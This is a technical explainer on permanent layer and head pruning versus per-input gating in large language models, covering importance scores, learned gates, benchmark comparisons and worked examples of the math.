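# Per-input gating and permanent layer pruning in neural networks: what each changes about the computation a model uses

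## Removing computation for all inputs or for each input

A neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic operations, using constants (called weights or parameters) learned from training data. After training, it does the same arithmetic for easy and hard inputs of the same length. Pruning reduces computation by leaving out some of this arithmetic. In static pruning, an engineer removes parts of the trained network once, and the same smaller network processes every input. In per-input gating, all the parts stay, and small learned functions called gates output "run" or "skip" for each part as the network processes an input. Per-input gating is also called dynamic pruning, input-dependent pruning or conditional computation, and gates are sometimes called routers. The original network, which runs every part for every input, is called the dense model.

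Most current work concerns large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It mostly deals with structured pruning, which removes whole units of a network rather than scattered single weights. Removing scattered weights does less damage for the same number removed, but graphics processors gain little speed from it. According to *From LLMs to LRMs* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia chips typically run faster only when more than 90% of the weights are removed, while language models usually collapse once more than half are gone.

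### A layer as an update to a running state

Nearly all of these language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers, its state, and passes that state through a stack of layers. LLaMA-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta that much of the research uses, has 32 of them. Each layer computes an update from the state and adds it on:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

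Here h(l) is the state that reaches layer l, and F is what the layer computes with its own weights. Because the layer adds F to the state, the model can skip the layer by adding nothing, which leaves h(l+1) = h(l). In a plain chain, where each layer's output replaces the previous one, a missing layer would leave the next layer without a usable input.

A layer has two steps, or sublayers, each of which adds its output to its input. Attention mixes information across tokens, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network or FFN) processes each token separately. *POP* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) writes the two steps as y = x + Attn(x) followed by x′ = y + FFN(y), so either one can be removed while the other still runs. Attention typically has only half as many parameters as the MLP, according to *GatePrune* (2025). It consists of heads, parallel units with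 their own weights, whose outputs are summed to give the attention update. Removing a head removes one term from that sum.

### One formula for both approaches

A single extra symbol covers everything above:

h(l+1) = h(l) + m(l)F(h(l)), where m(l) is 0 or 1

In static pruning, m(l) is a constant chosen before deployment, usually by measuring how much performance drops without layer l. A layer with m(l) = 0 can be deleted from the stored model. In per-input gating, m(l) is a function of the input, so the same layer may run for one sentence and not for the next.

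In *Channel selection using Gumbel Softmax*, Herrmann, Bowen and Zabih (2018) drew this distinction for image classifiers. They gated channels, the many filtered versions of the image that a layer outputs. Each channel had a gate that was 1 with some probability p and 0 otherwise. For pruning, p came from two learned numbers that did not depend on the input. For conditional computation, a tiny network calculated p from the data arriving at that layer. Both methods used the same training objective. In the pruning case, it pushed each probability towards 0 or 1, and a channel whose gate is stuck at 0 never runs, so the result was an ordinary pruned network. An input-dependent gate can also have a probability near 0 or 1 for any single image and still be open for, say, 30% of all images. On ResNet, a standard image classifier, the best pruned networks did 51% less computation and the best gated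 ones 45–52% less, so neither approach clearly saved more.

Choi (2025) makes the same distinction for individual neurons in *DynamicGate-MLP* and adds that a neuron whose gate is rarely open is a natural candidate for permanent removal.

A constant mask selects one subnetwork of the dense model, whereas a gated model contains many, and the set of units that runs for a given input is that input's route. A model with L layers has 2^L possible layer masks, about 4.3 billion for 32 layers, but methods differ widely in how many they allow. *BUDDY* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) always runs the first and last layers, then the highest-scoring layers in between. If 24 of 32 layers may run, it chooses 22 of the middle 30, which gives roughly 5.9 million possible routes. *Prompt-based Depth Pruning of Large Language Models* (Wee, Park and Lee, 2025) allows far fewer, because its router picks from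 a short list of precomputed layer sets.

The two approaches can be combined, since m(l) can be the product of a constant and a gate. *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) combines them at a finer scale, deleting individual weights offline and zeroing activations for each input. Removing a share s of the computation permanently and a share d of the remainder for each input saves 1 − (1 − s)(1 − d) in total, so s = 20% and d = 25% save 40%. In tests on Llama2-7B, the combination had the lowest perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) at every level of total pruning.

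### Three blocks, two allowed

In theory, the best possible gate does at least as well as the best fixed mask with the same number of layers, because a gate can make the same choice for every input. A small example shows where this argument fails.

Suppose a network has three blocks, only two of which may run, and skipping one doesn't change the updates from the others. Each block adds its update to a state that starts at 1. The updates are 0.5, 0.02 and 0.4 for input A, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.02 for input B. The dense model, which runs all three blocks, ends at 1.92 for both inputs, and the error is the distance from that value.

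| What gets skipped | Error on A | Error on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2 for both (static pruning) | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Block 2 for A, block 3 for B (correct gate) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Block 3 for A, block 2 for B (wrong gate) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The methods in all three rows do the same amount of computation. If A and B are equally common, a gate that is right half the time averages 0.21, the same as static pruning. The gate has to be more accurate to beat static pruning when the inputs are more alike. If nine inputs in ten resemble A, skipping block 2 for every input averages 0.058, while a gate that is right on 80% of inputs of either kind does worse, averaging 0.096. In this example, the gate has to be right more often than the most common kind of input occurs, which here means more than 90% of the time. Gating therefore helps only to the extent that the importance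 of blocks varies between inputs and the gate's output tracks that variation.

(The assumption about unchanged updates is false in a real network, where block 3 computes its update from whatever state block 2 left behind. Errors can then grow on the way up, or partly cancel.)

Zhou and colleagues removed layers of Llama2-7B one at a time and ranked them for each input by how much their removal increased perplexity. Layer 10's rank averaged about 15 but varied across inputs from 0, the first layer one would remove, to 26. Ranks exaggerate the variation in importance, though, because if a dozen middle layers matter about equally, tiny differences will change their order.

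Wee and colleagues report a closer counterpart to the toy example. In a pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B, they changed which block was omitted, dropping block 29 instead of block 30. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, fell from about 62% to 38%, while accuracy on two commonsense tests, PIQA and WinoGrande, held steady or rose slightly. They suggest that block 30 may contain more knowledge relevant to BoolQ. However, about 62% of BoolQ's validation questions have the answer "yes", so a model would get similar scores by answering "yes" to nearly everything before the swap and "no" to nearly everything after it. The swap may therefore have changed the model's default answer on BoolQ rather than the knowledge available to it.

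The other half of the condition, that the gate tracks the variation, is harder to meet. Zhou and colleagues compared methods on Llama3-8B with 8 of 32 layers removed. The best static method averaged 60.2% over eight benchmarks, while their own gate reached 61.2%, the router of Wee and colleagues 52.4%, and a third gated method, FiRST, 46.0%. In their own paper, Wee and colleagues report that their router beats static pruning by more than four points, so the ranking depends on who runs the comparison and how. Still, it is not rare for a gated model to do worse than a fixed mask at equal depth.

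### What to remove, and how often to decide

Two choices define any of these methods: the unit that can go, and how often the decision is made afresh.

The main structured units are layers, sublayers, attention heads, and columns of the weight matrices. *Beyond FLOPs* (Hu, Wu et al., 2026) classifies removing layers or sublayers as depth pruning and removing heads or columns as width pruning. A whole layer is the easiest to remove because the state has the same shape before and after it. Columns are harder to remove because cutting an output from one matrix makes the matching input of the next matrix useless, so both matrices have to shrink together.

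There is a good case for removing attention and MLP sublayers separately rather than whole layers. *SkipGPT* (Zhao, Ye et al., 2025) compared the state before and after each sublayer of LLaMA-2-7B on 15 consecutive tokens of a sentence, with a similarity near 1 meaning that the sublayer changed almost nothing. In the second layer, attention mostly scored 0.1 to 0.4 and the MLP 0.4 to 0.7. In the last layer, attention scored above 0.9 on every token, while the MLP stayed below 0.2. Keeping that whole layer means running an attention sublayer that changes little, and dropping it means losing an MLP that changes a lot. These results come from one sentence in one model, and a small change to the state may still matter for the answer, so they are a reason to try removing sublayers separately but not proof that it works better.

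A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill it processes the whole prompt in one pass, and in decode it generates the answer token by token. In both phases, each attention sublayer stores data about earlier tokens, called keys and values, in the KV cache, and uses it to compute attention for each new token.

The simplest schedule is to decide what to remove once, before deployment. The next simplest is to decide once per prompt and keep that choice for the whole answer. *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) picks rows and columns of the MLP matrices this way and caches the result as a small dense model, which runs as fast as a statically pruned one while the task stays the same. A decision per sequence applies one mask to all the tokens of a text. For a finished text, this is the same as deciding per prompt, but as a model generates an answer, a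 mask that suited the prompt may stop suiting later tokens. When Zhou and colleagues lengthened the context from 256 to 512 tokens, layer 14 went from fairly important to unimportant and back again, so their method recomputes the mask at every decoding step. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) instead refreshes it periodically, on the grounds that a fixed pattern degrades models that write out long chains of reasoning.

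Per-token decisions are the most fine-grained. Zhao and colleagues put a gate in front of every attention and MLP sublayer and compute each gate's decision separately for each token. In their sample sentence, 13 sublayers substantially changed the state of the token "plan", and 8 did so for "an".

Some methods fall between these schedules. He et al. skip the last third of the layers during prefill and run the full model during decode, so which layers run depends on the phase but not on the input. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their method averaged 68.5% over eight tasks, against 70.2% for the dense model and 34.9% for ShortGPT, a static method that removes a quarter of the layers in both phases. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their method scored 77.3% and ShortGPT 0.4%. The two methods were matched only on the amount of prefill arithmetic, though, and He et al.'s method saves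 no computation during decode.

These schedules make it hard to say how much of a model was pruned. Sparsity is the share of the dense model's computation that a method skips, and for a gated model it is usually an average. Zhao and colleagues count sublayer runs. A 100-token text takes 6,400 of them in LLaMA-2-7B, and at 25% sparsity 1,600 are skipped, regardless of which tokens they belong to. This count gives an attention sublayer and an MLP equal weight, although the MLP is typically twice as large, so two models with the same sparsity can differ in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations. A computation budget may limit FLOPs, time or memory, and the limit may apply on average or to every input. Wee and colleagues need a limit that applies to every input, because a phone with memory for only 24 layers cannot hold 26 for one input, even if it uses fewer for others. Quality after pruning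 also depends on whether the model has been repaired, usually by a short round of fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

### Where the methods and the names come from

Pruning dates from the 1980s, when researchers began to estimate which weights of a trained network they could delete with the least harm. Papers on permanent pruning and per-input gating appeared almost together towards the end of 2017. *Learning sparse neural networks through L₀ regularization* (2017), from OpenAI, described how to push weights to exactly zero during training. In *SkipNet*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2017) trained gates that skipped layers of an image classifier separately for each image. Their equation, G·(F + x) + (1 − G)·x for a layer whose normal output is F + x, simplifies to x + G·F, the mask formula above. SkipNet cut computation by 30% on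 ImageNet and by 86% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with accuracy within half a point of the original. Its first gates used 12.5% to 19% as much computation as the block they controlled, and a recurrent design reduced that to 0.04%. Later work has focused on language models, first with fixed layer removal and then with gates per token and per prompt, and most of the methods above date from 2025 and 2026.

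Researchers use these terms inconsistently. "Self-pruning" is a reasonable name for per-input gating, since the network drops parts of itself for one input and can use them again for the next, but the term also covers networks that learn during training which parts to remove permanently. *Self-Pruning Neural Networks with Regularized Auxiliary Variables* (2023), a patent application, uses it for a network that deletes its own neurons between training steps. *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning* (2026) uses learned gates that also prune permanently, but under another name. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes gating, which suppresses units, from pruning, which removes them, but both respond to training signals. In *Towards Efficient Automatic Self-Pruning of Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), "self-pruning" means that a language model proposes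 how much to cut from each layer, which produces one fixed, smaller model. Despite its name, *GatePrune* permanently removes attention sublayers, which it selects from the weights alone, without using any input.

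## How to remove layers and attention heads permanently

Static pruning sets the mask m(l) once, before deployment, so nearly all the difficulty lies in deciding which entries become 0. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the unit to remove: whole layers (many papers call them blocks), single attention or MLP sublayers, or attention heads.
2. Run the dense model on a small set of sample texts, the calibration set, and compute an importance score for every unit.
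3. Delete the lowest-scoring units until the model fits the budget.
4. Repair what remains with a short round of LoRA fine-tuning.
5. Test the model again, on the tasks it will have to do.

Many methods exempt the first and last layers from step 3. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that deleting the last layer of Llama2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only that layer's MLP raised it to 12.35, and deleting only its attention raised it to 7.65. They think the last MLP works as part of the output step, which turns the final state into probabilities for the next token.

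### Comparing a layer's input with its output

The cheapest scores follow from the residual formula. If F(h) barely changes the state, the next layer receives almost the same input with or without it. Men and colleagues measure this with a score they call Block Influence:

BI(l) = 1 − the average over tokens of cos(h(l), h(l+1))

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a layer changes nothing, its input and output have a cosine of 1, and the layer scores 0. The calibration texts need no labels, and one run through them gives the scores of all layers.

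Here is the calculation for two layers, a text of two tokens, and states of two numbers each. For simplicity, both layers receive the same input.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Cosines | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | (4, 3) → (3, 4) | (0, 5) → (0, 6) | 0.96 and 1 | 0.02 |
| Layer B | (4, 3) → (5, 0) | (0, 5) → (3, 4) | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.20 |

For layer A and token 1, the dot product is 4·3 + 3·4 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Layer A has the lower score, so the method deletes it. Layer A also made token 2's state a fifth longer, but this doesn't affect the score because a cosine doesn't depend on length. A score of 0.02 is not unusual. *FoldGPT* (2024) reports cosines above 0.9 for most middle layers of the language models it covers.

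Men and colleagues removed 10 of the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B this way, and its accuracy on MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, fell only from 55.0% to 52.2%. The smaller Llama-2-7B kept 86% of its average score over thirteen benchmarks after losing 27% of its parameters. But on one of them, XSum, where the model has to write a one-sentence summary, its score fell from 19.4 to 0.67. The other benchmarks mostly require choosing among given answers, which a badly damaged model can often still do.

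### Removing a unit and measuring the damage

A more direct approach is to run the model without each unit in turn and measure how much worse it performs. The most common measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. A unit's score is the rise in perplexity when the model runs without it. This takes one run through the calibration set per unit instead of one run in total.

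Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, measure accuracy on a task instead:

relevance(l) = 1 − (accuracy without l − guessing rate) / (dense accuracy − guessing rate)

They set either difference to zero if it is negative. If accuracy is 25% from guessing, 65% for the dense model, and 45% for the model without layer l, the layer's relevance is 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. A negative relevance means that the model got better without the layer, which does happen.

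Gradient-based scores estimate the damage without removing anything. A unit's update is multiplied by a continuous mask value m, so that the unit adds mF(h). The derivative of the model's loss with respect to m, at m = 1, gives the effect of turning the unit down slightly. Extending that slope in a straight line to m = 0 predicts the damage from removing the unit completely. One forward and one backward pass per text provide the slopes for all units. The prediction can be wrong because the loss may not change linearly with m. If the loss is 2 + 3(1 − m)², for example, the slope at m = 1 is zero, so the predicted damage is zero, but the true damage is 3. Training also pushes these slopes towards zero, because scaling a unit's update is the same as scaling its output weights, which training has already adjusted.

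Hinostroza and colleagues compared the scores by removing a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, with no repair afterwards. They recomputed every score after each removal. All methods used the same calibration data, a mix of training questions from the eight benchmarks they tested on. Guessing would average about 34% on these benchmarks.

| Score | Mean accuracy | Time to prune |
|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 70.0% | – |
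| Drop in accuracy | 65.0% | 4.6 hours |
| Input–output similarity | 60.1% | 9 minutes |
| Gradient estimate | 56.1% | 10.4 hours |
| Change in output probabilities | 55.4% | 4.8 hours |
| Rise in perplexity | 47.1% | 4.6 hours |

(The times are averages over four other calibration sets. The gradient method was the slowest here, even though in principle it needs few passes.)

The comparison favors the accuracy score because it identifies layers that do not matter for these same benchmarks. Its result dropped to 50.2% when the calibration set was C4, a collection of ordinary web text, while the similarity score stayed near 60% regardless of the calibration data. The similarity score, which takes nine minutes, is therefore safer for an engineer who does not know what the model will be used for.

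### Learned gates that ignore the input

Instead of computing a score, one can let training find it. As Herrmann and colleagues did with image channels, Svirsky, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Train Less, Infer Faster*, give every row and column of a weight matrix a gate with one learned number μ, the same for all inputs. During training the gate's value is

ω = max(0, min(1, 0.5 + μ + ε))

where ε is random noise with standard deviation 0.5. The noise lets a gate be sometimes open and sometimes shut, so that training can compare the two. At μ = 0 the gate is above zero 84% of the time, at μ = −0.5 half the time, and at μ = −1 only 16% of the time. A penalty on the expected share of open gates pushes μ down, until that share reaches a target. The original weights stay frozen; only the gates and the small bias terms change. After training, the engineer cuts out the rows and columns whose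 gates have closed. The method removes 20–40% of a model's parameters while adapting it to one task, so step 4 happens along the way.

*CausalGate* (Nair, Regmi and Rizk, 2026) combines learned gates with a measurement of the damage caused by removing a sublayer. Its units are the 44 attention and MLP sublayers of TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model. For each batch of text, the method sets one sublayer's output to zero, runs the rest of the model as usual, and compares the resulting next-token probabilities, p, with the dense model's, q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p·log(p/q) over all tokens. If the dense model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a sublayer whose removal changes them to 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.51, and one whose removal changes them to 0.88 and 0.12 scores 0.002.

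These measurements vary from batch to batch, so the method keeps a running average for each sublayer and trains one number per sublayer to match it, with a penalty when the numbers rank two sublayers in the wrong order. The 44 numbers do not depend on the input, so CausalGate performs static pruning despite its name. It removes two sublayers at the 5% tier and four at the 10% tier.

| Perplexity on WikiText / C4 | 5% removed | 10% removed |
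|---|---|---|
| CausalGate | 16.0 / 10.8 | 18.5 / 12.8 |
| Input–output similarity (AdaSkip) | 27.1 / 26.4 | 40.4 / 43.8 |
| Smallest activations | 25.3 / 19.6 | 81.1 / 161.9 |

The dense model has a perplexity of 13.6 on WikiText and 9.9 on C4. The last row is a baseline that removes the sublayers with the smallest outputs. Between the two tiers, removing two more sublayers raises its C4 perplexity from 20 to 162. Output size measures how much a sublayer writes into the state, but not whether later layers depend on it.

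CausalGate's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a passage, fell from 48.4% to 41.0% at the 10% tier, and its WikiText perplexity reached 67 at the 20% tier. At the 5% tier, GateSkip, a gated method, had lower WikiText perplexity than CausalGate.

### Heads that attend mainly to the first token

All the scores so far treat a unit as a black box. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) scores heads using a known quirk of attention. For every token, a head distributes weights over that token and the ones before it, and the weights must add up to 1. A head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere, and many heads put it on the special marker that opens every text, which has no content of its own. The paper calls these sink heads, and scores each head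 by the average weight that tokens give to the marker. If the four tokens of a text give it 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the head scores 0.9. A high score means the head is dispensable, so the method removes the highest-scoring heads first.

In a test that switched off one head at a time in three models, accuracy on MMLU hardly changed when the head had a high sink score. Switching off heads with low scores had less predictable effects, and in some cases hurt accuracy. At a pruning ratio of 25%, removing heads from Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, raised perplexity from 10.2 to 13.6 and lowered average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 71.6% to 69.4%.

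For whole layers they average the sink scores of a layer's heads. Removing a quarter of Gemma-3-12B's layers gave these results:

| Rule for choosing layers | Perplexity | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 10.2 | 71.6% |
| Sink score | 64.0 | 54.7% |
| Latest layers first | 191 | 46.6% |
| Earliest layers first | 3,968 | 34.0% |
| Size of weights | 173,294 | 39.0% |
| Weights times activations (Wanda) | 18 million | 35.1% |
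| Block Influence | 306 million | 34.1% |

Guessing evenly among Gemma's roughly 262,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 262,000. The last two models do far worse than that because they give the correct next token almost no probability. The bottom rows are also close to the 34% that guessing earns on these benchmarks. Deleting layers from the end, which takes no calibration, beat every established score.

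The gap depends a lot on the model. On the larger Gemma-3-27B, with the same share of layers removed, perplexity was nearly the same with Block Influence (25.0) as with the sink score (22.4). On Llama-3.1-8B, every rule sent perplexity above 1,000, and deleting the latest layers gave better accuracy than the sink score, 42.6% against 39.0%. The weight-based rules also differ slightly from the published ones, because Sok and colleagues built them by averaging scores meant for heads and channels over a whole layer. Still, the table shows that a rule that works well on one model can badly damage another.

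They also found that removing heads can harm written answers much more than multiple-choice answers. When they removed heads from Qwen3-4B (an open model from Alibaba) at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, its average on the multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 64.9% to 64.3%. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written solutions, fell from 86.1% to 31.7%.

### How a low-scoring unit can still matter

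A similarity score can mislead when a later layer amplifies a small change, as layer A from the worked example shows. Token 1 is (3, 4) with layer A in place and (4, 3) without it, and these two states have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Suppose a later MLP computes 10·max(0, b − a) from a state (a, b) and adds the result to b. With layer A, the MLP adds 10 and the state becomes (3, 14). Without layer A, the MLP adds nothing and the state stays (4, 3).

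Hinostroza and colleagues call this the snowball effect. They prove that for any labelled dataset, one can construct a transformer with perfect accuracy whose accuracy falls to zero when the layer ranked least important by cosine similarity is removed. A similar effect occurs in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its layer 16 looks unimportant by cosine similarity, but removing it lowers accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets. Across the middle layers of three models, the similarity score correlated moderately with the change in accuracy for Pythia (−0.46) and weakly for Mistral (−0.23) and OLMo (−0.15).

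The paper also reports that similarity gives a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure overstates the problem, because a near miss in ordering 28 layers counts as an error and random ranks would be wrong 96% of the time. The rate of substantial errors, 53.6%, is more informative but still high.

Averaging also causes errors. A layer that leaves 19 of 20 tokens unchanged and transforms the twentieth, with a cosine of 0.2, has a Block Influence of 0.8/20 = 0.04. A layer that changes every token slightly, with a cosine of 0.95 each, scores 0.05 and is kept instead, even though the token the first layer transforms might decide the answer. Measured damage has the same weakness when averaged over inputs. Nair and colleagues note this limitation in CausalGate, since a sublayer that is unimportant on average may be needed for particular inputs. Any permanent mask has this problem, however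 good the score.

Scoring methods also rate each unit separately, although units interact. If two heads copy the same name from the prompt, the model loses the name only if both are removed. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer can raise or lower the importance of others. Testing every combination would be thorough, but there are about 10.5 million ways to remove 8 layers out of 32. Greedy methods instead remove the least important layer, score the rest again, and repeat, which takes 32 + 31 + … + 25 = 228 tests.

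*Task-aware Block Pruning with Output Distribution Signals for Large Language Models* (Jo, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compares two perplexity-based methods: SLEB, which rescores after each removal, and Shortened LLaMA, which scores only once. With 8 of 32 layers removed from Mistral-7B, SLEB averaged 62.0% over seven benchmarks and Shortened LLaMA 53.2%. On LLaMA-3-8B, SLEB led by four points with 4 layers removed, but the two were level at 8. So rescoring often helps, but not always. Rescoring may also partly explain why similarity did tolerably in the tests of Hinostroza and colleagues, who rescored, and so badly in those of Sok and colleagues, who followed the original method. This is only a guess, because the models and test conditions also differed.

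### Heads, sublayers or whole layers

Smaller units allow a more precise choice, but removing each one saves less. Heads are the smallest of the three, and how safely one can remove them depends on how many the model has. Sok and colleagues found that removing a low-scoring head did more harm in Gemma-3-4B, which has 272 heads, than in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024. They removed heads by setting their output weights to zero, which is enough to measure the effect on quality, but the model does just as much arithmetic until someone shrinks the matrices.

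In CausalGate's measurements, a few MLPs had a very large effect on the output, while many attention sublayers, especially late ones, had little. This fits what Men and colleagues saw in the last layer of Llama2-7B. The difference supports scoring MLPs and attention sublayers separately, as Zhao and colleagues did with their similarity measurements.

Sok and colleagues removed 12.5% of Gemma-3-4B's parameters in two ways. Perplexity was 20 after they removed 4 whole layers and 2.5 million after they removed only attention sublayers. Attention holds so few of this model's parameters that saving the same amount took 23 of its 34 attention sublayers, including ones the score ranked as important. The result shows that removing attention alone cannot save a large share of the parameters, but it doesn't show that a late attention sublayer is hard to remove.

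Jo and colleagues tested JointLayerDrop, which removes single sublayers, against methods that remove whole layers. With the equivalent of two layers removed, LLaMA-3-8B averaged 62.4% under JointLayerDrop and 73.5% under Shortened LLaMA. With a quarter of the model removed, JointLayerDrop's perplexity was no longer a valid number. They argue that removing half a layer disrupts how its parts work together. However, JointLayerDrop also chooses what to remove by similarity, so the experiment changed both the unit removed and the scoring method. A sensible approach is to score sublayers separately for small cuts and remove whole layers for large ones.

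### Pruning for one task

You can remove more of a model that will only do one task. Hinostroza and colleagues pruned a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B separately for each benchmark, using that benchmark's training questions and the accuracy score. Average accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 70.0% for the dense model. On BoolQ, the pruned model scored 84.0% and the dense model 82.0%. A layer's importance can also depend on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and about 1% on a set of programming tasks.

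Jo and colleagues compute task-specific scores in much less time. They attach a copy of the model's output step to every layer, so that each layer produces a provisional answer. On 1,024 multiple-choice science questions, they allow only the answer options as outputs and record the entropy of each layer's answer, which measures how undecided the answer is. Four equally likely options have an entropy of 2 bits, and probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.36 bits. One version of the score is the share of questions on which the layer lowers the entropy, and another is the average size of the change. The method removes the layers with the lowest scores. On one A100 graphics processor it took 72 seconds, against 228 for SLEB.

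With 8 of LLaMA-3-8B's 32 layers removed, their method averaged 60.9% over seven benchmarks, and the next best averaged 56.6%. About three quarters of that lead comes from BoolQ, where their pruned model scored 64.3% and the two perplexity-based methods scored about 42%. As in the block swap of Wee and colleagues, these scores are close to what a model would score by always answering "yes" or always "no", so the difference may mostly reflect which answer each model defaults to. SLEB beat their method on ARC-Easy, the source of the calibration questions, 61.8% to 53.8%. With 2 layers removed, their method's lead was smaller but steadier, averaging 74.6% against 73.5%.

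The choice of calibration data also mattered less consistently than the idea suggests. With the entropy-lowering score, multiple-choice calibration gave 62.9% and Wikipedia text 58.0%, but with the size-of-change score Wikipedia text was slightly better. Knowing the task clearly helps if one measures accuracy on it directly, but it is less certain that a substitute score that takes less compute captures the same information.

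### Repairing the model and testing it in use

LoRA adds the product of two narrow matrices, A and B, to a weight matrix W, which becomes W + ABᵀ. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a width of 8, it trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. With this training, the remaining layers can adjust to the states they receive after pruning.

Repair makes the choice of score much less important for moderate cuts. Hinostroza and colleagues pruned and repaired LLaMA-3-8B, and rescaled accuracy so that 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score. At 25% pruning, choosing layers by accuracy gave 60.5, choosing by similarity gave 59.6, and choosing at random was competitive with both. At 50%, the three methods scored 42.2, 31.2 and 20.5, respectively. At 75%, all three lost most of their accuracy. These figures are probably a little high because the test questions were used to decide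 when to stop training. Someone who can fine-tune the model and only wants to remove a quarter of the layers need not spend hours on scoring.

The final step, testing, is the easiest to skimp on, because a good score feels like evidence. *PruneCheck* (Tran Thanh, Doan and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such scores can be trusted on models that control a simulated robot arm. In these models, a module that plans movements reads from a language model through 24 connections, each with a learned gate, a single number that does not change with the input. A large gate might seem to indicate an important connection. For each of eight released versions of the model, the researchers kept only one connection and ran 150 attempts at household tasks from the same starting positions as the unpruned model. They also ran the model with no connections, to check that the connections mattered.

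Keeping only the deepest connection was enough on all eight versions, with success rates between 2.0 points lower and 3.3 points higher than the original. That connection had the largest gate in five versions. In the other three, a different connection had the largest gate, and keeping only that one did about as badly as keeping none. On one of these versions, it lowered the success rate by 90.7 points, compared with 92.0 points for removing every connection.

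Block Influence did worse, choosing a sufficient connection on only two of the eight. On one set of tasks, its choice reduced success from 100% to 0%. The score was designed for picking layers to delete, though, not connections to keep. Each set of 150 attempts took about 3 hours on an old graphics processor, and the researchers estimated that the whole check takes 6 to 9 hours per version.

Always keeping the deepest connection would have been right every time here, but only testing could show this, and the rule would not work for every model. In OpenFlamingo-3B, which writes captions for images, 24 similar gates control how much image information reaches the text model. Keeping just the four connections with the largest gates recovered only 16% of the image's contribution to caption quality. Removing any single connection had little effect, and the correlation between a gate's size and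 the loss from removing its connection was 0.05.

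## How to train gates that choose what to run for each input

An engineer can find a permanent mask by removing units and measuring the damage, but a gate has to work on every new input, so it needs training. Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps that lower the loss (the measure of the network's errors). This is difficult for gates because a sublayer either runs or doesn't, and a tiny change to a gate usually leaves that decision the same. Most methods get around this by making the decisions random or smooth during training. SkipGPT, the method of Zhao and colleagues, does both, and its gates are simple enough to work through by hand.

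### One token at one gate

With one gate per sublayer, LLaMA-2-7B has 64 gates. Each gate is a two-column matrix that turns the token's state x into two scores, one for skipping the sublayer and one for running it. The gate's decision sets the mask value g in x′ = x + g·F(x) to 1 for run and 0 for skip. The 64 gates add only 0.007% to the model's parameters.

Suppose the state is (2, 1), the gate's skip column is (0.5, −1), and its run column is (0.3, 0.5). The skip score is 2·0.5 − 1·1 = 0 and the run score is 2·0.3 + 1·0.5 = 1.1. A softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of both exponentials, which gives probabilities of 25% for skip and 75% for run.

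During training, the gate adds random noise to each score and picks the option with the higher total. The noise is −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. This noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so the gate picks each option with exactly its assigned probability. If u is 0.8 for skip and 0.4 for run, the noise is 1.50 and 0.09, and the totals are 1.50 and 1.19. The token skips, as one in four such tokens would, and its state stays (2, 1). As with learned gates that ignore the input, the noise lets training try both options.

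Taking the higher total still gives no usable gradient, because raising the run score slightly would not change the outcome. SkipGPT therefore also computes a soft version of the decision:

soft g = 1 / (1 + exp((skip total − run total)/τ))

The constant τ is the temperature. With τ = 1 and the totals above, soft g is 0.42. This combination of Gumbel noise and a softmax is called the Gumbel-softmax. The forward pass, which computes the model's output, uses the hard value 0. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, treats the gate's value as 0.42. This is the straight-through estimator, and it takes one line of code, `hard − stopgrad(soft) + soft`. The function `stopgrad` makes the backward pass treat its argument as a constant, so the two soft terms cancel in the forward pass, but gradients still flow through the last one.

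Suppose the backward pass shows that letting a little of F(x) through would lower the text's total loss at a rate of 0.4. A penalty for running too much, explained below, offsets 0.125 of this, leaving 0.275. Multiplying by the slope of the soft value, 0.42·0.58 = 0.24, gives 0.067 for the run score. Multiplying that by the state gives changes proportional to 0.134 and 0.067 for the run column, and the same changes with opposite signs for the skip column. With a step size of 0.1, much larger than usual, the probability of running the sublayer for this state rises from 75% to 76%.

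The rate of 0.4 depends on F(x), so training has to compute the update even for tokens that skip it, and the gates save computation only after training.

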